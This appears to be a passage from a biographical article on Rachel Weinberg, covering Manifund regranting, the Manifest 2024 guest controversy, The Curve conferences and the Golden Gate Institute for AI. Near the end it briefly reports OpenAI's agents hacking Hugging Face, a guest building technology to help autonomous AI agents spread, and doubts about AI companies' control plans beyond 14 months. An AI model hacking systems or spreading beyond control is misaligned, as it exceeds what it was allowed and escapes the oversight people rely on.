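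The Timaeus case shows that Weinberg backed a good project early, but not that she found it, since Hubinger had the private knowledge and moved first. Her public reasons for backing it may have helped a little. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* says that Hubinger's, Abramovitch's and Weinberg's explanations were useful evidence when Timaeus approached larger funders. A year earlier, Manifund (2025) had credited comments by Hubinger and Kidd.

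### Talent, money and the Bay Area

Weinberg also supported MATS, because she thought AI safety lacked talented people more than money. That was debatable in 2023, when the collapse of FTX had reduced the field's funding and Manifund considered EA as a whole short of money. Her view looks stronger now, because in 2026 Manifund was expecting a surge in donations from Anthropic and OpenAI employees and worried that there were too few good projects to fund.

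Even with a shortage of talent, a regrantor's money may be better spent elsewhere than on MATS. In 2025 Manifund wrote that it was less excited by a grant Hubinger had made to MATS than by his grants to the people he had mentored there, who had less money and were less visible to big funders.

When a reader complained in July 2023 that the regrantors came from too few places, Weinberg agreed that geography mattered. She wrote that much of the unhappiness about funding came from how much harder it was to get money without good connections in the Bay Area. She was disappointed that the programme had so little representation even from the UK, EA's other hub, and attributed this to Manifund being based in San Francisco. One regrantor, who lived in Latin America, disagreed with the premise. He said his location had basically no effect on what he funded, and that what counted was knowing about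 different opportunities.

Both have a point, and the Timaeus grant shows the difficulty. It happened quickly because Hubinger already knew Hoogland. An equally able person whom no regrantor had met would have had to rely on the open call. Regranting is fast because it uses personal networks, so it can reach new places only by recruiting regrantors who already know people there. Manifund began doing this within a week of the launch, when it added Renan Araujo, who had contacts across Southeast Asia, India and South America. By 2025, geographic coverage was one of its listed criteria for choosing regrantors. Weinberg was not among the first ten regrantors it announced that year.

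## Manifest, The Curve and the Golden Gate Institute for AI, 2024 to 2026

Weinberg was on a conference's staff when she met Chen, and she returned to organising events in 2024. She began with the second year of Manifest, the forecasting festival that Manifold and Manifund host. Chen credited the first festival, which drew 250 people in September 2023, to Saul Munn, David Chee and himself. Manifest (2024) lists Weinberg, Munn and Chen as the team for the second.

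Her role after that is uncertain. In 2025 Manifest listed Chee as head organiser, Chen as an adviser, and someone identified only as Rachel as lead organiser. Several people named Rachel work in the same circles, so the listing isn't enough to credit Weinberg.

### Manifest 2024

The second festival ran from 7 to 9 June at Lighthaven, a former inn that now hosts conferences. According to *Come to Manifest 2024 (June 7-9 in Berkeley)*, the organisers hoped for 500 to 700 people, at least twice as many as the year before. They also added a summer camp in the week between the festival and LessOnline, an earlier weekend for bloggers from the rationalist community, which is devoted to better reasoning and overlaps with EA. At the camp, people could work side by side during the day and go to talks and karaoke in the evening.

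The speakers included the statistician Nate Silver, the economist Robin Hanson and Scott Alexander. Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024) describes a lecture on the derivative of a discontinuous function, a debate about AI, and a night market where people traded rare items. There was also a session on Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, and wrestling in the park. In *Why so many racists at Manifest*, Chen (2024) explained that he had invited people from many fields in the hope that more of them would take up prediction markets. On the feedback form, attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the festival to a friend at an average of 9.0 out of 10.

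Chen wrote that post to answer critics, and it gives the clearest account of who chose the guests. He invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests himself, and told anyone angry about them to blame him rather than Weinberg or Munn. But the three organisers had discussed the guest list a couple of months before the festival because they worried that it included too many controversial people.

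### The complaint about the guests

The main complaint came from a pseudonymous attendee who had mostly enjoyed the festival. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), posted on the EA Forum, the attendee praised the conversations and called the people extremely friendly, but objected to a group interested in eugenics and "human biodiversity", a label for theories of genetic differences between races that critics call scientific racism. Some of this group dropped hints about "demographics", or used slurs, to test how receptive strangers were.

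The attendee counted eight people of this kind among the special guests of LessOnline and Manifest. Manifest's website featured 57 speakers, so the eight made up at most 14% of that list. But the attendee argued that these guests had attracted a significant number of others, who came mainly for the same subjects. The post gave few examples of what people had said because the attendee feared being identified by the details. The attendee suggested that the organisers run an anonymous survey to find out how common such talk had been.

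While the attendee was drafting the post, the Guardian published its own critical report, partly about FTX's attempt to recover about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind Lighthaven. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* (2024), the Guardian singled out guests including Brian Chau, who ran a nonprofit that favours faster AI development, and Malcolm and Simone Collins, who want people to have more children.

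Even some of the festival's critics faulted the Guardian's report. One, a journalist, found so many errors in it that he would have been embarrassed to publish it. The attendee also called it flawed, but agreed that Manifest had given a platform to many problematic people. The attendee's account is the better evidence of what the festival was like, because the Guardian's two reporters didn't go.

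### Weinberg's answer

Weinberg was the last of the three organisers to reply to the attendee, and she was broadly sympathetic. She thought she could defend each of the controversial invitations on its own. She wrote that the Collinses "simply do not hold racist views" and were provocative online as a strategy but generous and friendly in person. She disagreed with Chau about almost everything, found some of his writing on race and gender mean, and thought he was doing a lot of harm on AI. But he had come to debate Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. The session was very popular, and a friend of Weinberg's in AI safety said they had learned a lot about Chau's views from it.

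She valued such meetings more generally. Richard Hanania, a writer with a largely right-leaning readership, had come to the first Manifest and said afterwards that talking to trans women there had opened his mind. Weinberg didn't want the festival to ban ideas or people.

Even so, she concluded that "the concentration of the edgy people was weirdly high", and apologised to the attendee. She explained, borrowing a point from another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, that the organisers had been open to a few provocative guests early on. Similar people then felt that the event was for them and were keener to come, and they attracted others like them. This probably also put off people of the opposite kind, but organisers rarely notice who has decided not to come.

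Weinberg thought she might have interrupted this by leaving some of the controversial guests off Manifest's website, which didn't list everyone who got a free ticket anyway. She was unsure about the idea because it might have looked as though the organisers were hiding them. She disliked contrarianism for its own sake and the use of slurs, and said she would like to nudge any future Manifest away from both.

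Her explanation is convincing, but it weakens her defence of the individual invitations. If each provocative guest makes the next one more likely to come and puts other people off, an organiser has to consider those effects before inviting each guest. The Chau debate is her best example because the organisers had provided an opponent, whereas a guest who comes to give a talk and chat with admirers may not face one.

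A professional forecaster who ran an AI think tank replied to Chen's post that he would normally be very enthusiastic about Manifest, but stayed away because of guests like Hanania. Chen found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful", but thought there was more to Hanania than provocation. He had tried to offset the controversial guests by inviting people who were "warm, kind and gracious", and thought he could have done more of this. The forecaster just wanted to talk about forecasting and didn't want to be one of the people balancing out the controversial guests.

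Weinberg accepted that Manifest was losing someone it would have valued. She objected only to his suggestion that the organisers thought it was fun to be edgy. She said the fun was the singing and the s'mores, and that they could drop all of that and still invite Hanania, or keep it and invite only the kindest people they knew. Her correction is fair, but it doesn't address his complaint about the guests.

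Another commenter disliked much of Hanania's writing but said he belonged at the festival because he had championed prediction markets and often challenged his own readers. This commenter would rather the forecaster stayed away than lose the chance to argue with Hanania. The organisers couldn't please everyone, so they had to decide whom they most wanted to attend. Manifest's 2025 website still showed good odds that Hanania would attend.

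### The Curve

Five months after the festival, Weinberg ran The Curve, a conference designed to bring together a mix of guests. Its prospectus for sponsors, *Transformative AI discourse in >280 characters*, described a planned gathering of 150 people from 22 to 24 November 2024. The organisers would invite most of them personally. They wanted people from AI companies, safety research, policy, journalism and investment, and they wanted advocates of slowing AI down as well as advocates of open-source AI and faster progress. The prospectus listed Weinberg as the contact for sponsors, and the standard package cost $10,000.

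More people came than planned, and the conference has since become an annual event:

| Year | Dates | Attendance | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22–24 November | 220 | Mostly by direct invitation |
| 2025 | 3–5 October | 350 | By invitation or application |
| 2026 | 2–4 October | A few hundred | Invitation only, but people could apply for one |

Before the second conference, the Golden Gate Institute for AI said it looked for people who expected AI to transform the world, were working to influence how, were exceptional at their jobs and could disagree constructively. It valued conversation more than talks, so the organisers encouraged guests to skip sessions, gave them a roster for finding people to meet, and kept the venue open late into the night. Most talks led into an office hour with the speaker. One series of talks followed the Chatham House Rule, under which listeners may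 share what they hear but not reveal who said it, so speakers could go beyond their public positions.

Second Thoughts' *Announcing the Golden Gate Institute for AI* quotes several guests who liked the first conference a great deal. Dave Kasten, an AI policy consultant, said he understood much better how people as different as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, viewed AI. Eric Gastfriend, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was surprised at how easy it was to talk to major figures in the field. The organisers chose these quotations, so they show the conference at its best rather than the average guest's experience.

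The journalist Casey Newton was more critical, calling the conference highly useful but a bit one-sided in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that it was "long on existential dread" and that he couldn't remember hearing anyone say AI development should speed up. Newton was only one guest at an event with many private conversations, and Ball had taken part in a debate about legal liability for AI models. But his complaint resembles the one about Manifest, though a different group dominated there. Weinberg had noticed in June that organisers rarely see the people who stay away. Careful invitations don't entirely solve that problem, because the people an organiser most needs can still decline.

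### A think tank built on the conference

The Curve led directly to the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which Weinberg founded in 2025 with Steve Newman and Taren Stinebrickner-Kauffman. Newman had co-founded Writely, the startup that became Google Docs. Stinebrickner-Kauffman had run a venture fund for social causes and advised nonprofits on using AI.

Newman gave his own reasons for the institute in his announcement. He was frustrated that even someone with 40 years in technology couldn't reconcile what experts were saying about AI. He contrasted *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence could arrive within about three years, with a podcast interview in which two equally qualified researchers said human-level AI was 30 years away. He feared that policymakers would miss opportunities or stumble into disasters while the experts talked past one another. The Curve had persuaded him that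 getting the right people into a room could help a lot.

The institute therefore holds The Curve and smaller meetings, and publishes analysis for a general audience in *Second Thoughts*, which had been Newman's personal newsletter. Its work covers how fast AI will advance, how AI will affect the economy and democracy, and how to make the most of AI's benefits. The smaller meetings are meant to produce material for the newsletter. One led to an article on human activities that AI was still bad at.

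Newman thanked Weinberg and Stinebrickner-Kauffman for helping to write the announcement and promised that both would write for the newsletter. Weinberg doesn't seem to have published an article there under her own name. Her published views on AI are mostly asides in discussions of funding and events, and it would be a mistake to assume she shares Newman's.

### The 2025 conference

The second Curve, which Manifund co-hosted, drew 350 people, 100 more than the Golden Gate Institute for AI had expected. The institute's sponsorship packages also grew, and now ran from $8,000 to $80,000. It offered eight packages of $20,000 or more, worth $280,000 in total, and each included a session on the programme. Selling sessions is common at conferences, but it is awkward at this one because the organisers ask guests to trust that they chose the programme for its quality.

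The range of guests had widened to include Joe Allen of the right-wing talk show *War Room* and Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers. In Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve*, Weingarten wrote that she had heard dozens of concrete ideas, some of which her union hoped to use when training its members. Clark noticed that AI safety researchers and the hard right shared some fears about AI and might form a coalition.

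*Reflections on The Curve 2025* (2025), written by someone who helped run the sessions, plausibly attributes this openness to the organisers' careful choice of guests, which led people to let their guard down and make friends in opposing camps. The writer guessed that this was the most valuable thing about the conference.

The same care limited the range of opinion on one important question. Mowshowitz (2025) reported in *Bending the Curve* that the organisers put up a chart on which guests could mark how much AI would eventually matter. An 8 put it level with electricity or the internet, a 9 with agriculture or fire, and a 10 with the rise of the human species. Most of the dozens of pins were at 10, and only one was at 8. The person who had set up the board explained that he had placed that pin only to show people how to vote.

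The conference selects for people who expect AI to be transformative, so the chart is weak evidence of expert opinion in general. The guests' views varied, though. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Sayash Kapoor among participants from the first two years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, even complained that many of the 2025 sessions were based on the unstated assumption that AI would stop improving near its current level.

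Mowshowitz had a wonderful time, but he also noted that some strong disagreements went undiscussed. One guest told people that he worked for a rogue AI and was building technology to help autonomous AI agents spread. People responded with "polite confusion". Mowshowitz thought this guest was content for AIs to take over the world. A commenter suggested that it would have been better to ask the man politely why he was doing it. The Curve's guests were good at being civil, but combining civility with confrontation is harder than the organisers' description suggests.

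The journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote after the 2025 conference that the distance between The Curve and the rest of the world "remains vast". In *A Coalition For The Future*, a guest essay for the newsletter, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued for carrying the conference's spirit of cooperation further. Most evidence that the conference matters still comes from people describing what they learned or whom they met, and few have pointed to a decision they made differently because of it.

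### The 2026 conference

By the third year the guests had more political power. The Golden Gate Institute for AI announced speakers including US House members Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs; the president of the SEIU, a large service workers' union; Anthropic's chief science officer; and the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Individual tickets cost $450 to $1,200, with discounts and occasional travel help for people who couldn't afford to attend. Journalists applied like everyone else and wore a press badge by default.

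The mood at The Curve was darker in 2026. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Eli Pariser, who wrote *The Filter Bubble*, described it as sunny on the surface, with "fear and dread bordering on panic" underneath (Pariser, 2026). He thought one cause was an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Most people he spoke to expected AI systems to begin taking over AI research within three to six months unless something changed. A friend at a major AI company told him that every company had a plan for keeping its systems under control for the next 14 months, but that nobody had a reasonable plan beyond that.

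Several speakers went further and said the world may want to limit how intelligent AI systems become. Newsroom America's *Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), which summarises a report by Platformer, adds that they gave few details of how a limit would work. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, so Platformer couldn't name them. The rule may well have made them more candid, but it also kept the public from learning whether any of them could impose such a limit.

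### What Weinberg does now

Weinberg's part in the 2026 conference is unclear. In April of that year, Newman still named her as the institute's Director of Events, but the conference's website listed someone called Meghan as Director of The Curve and as the contact for sponsors, a job Weinberg had done in 2024. Weinberg may have overseen Meghan's work on The Curve, the institute's largest event, or she may equally have stepped back from it.

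The date she left Manifund is also unclear. Manifest's website still listed her as Manifund's co-founder and software engineer in mid-2024, and by the following spring Newman was introducing her as his co-founder at the new institute. Neither she nor Manifund seems to have announced the change, and she may have done both jobs for a time.
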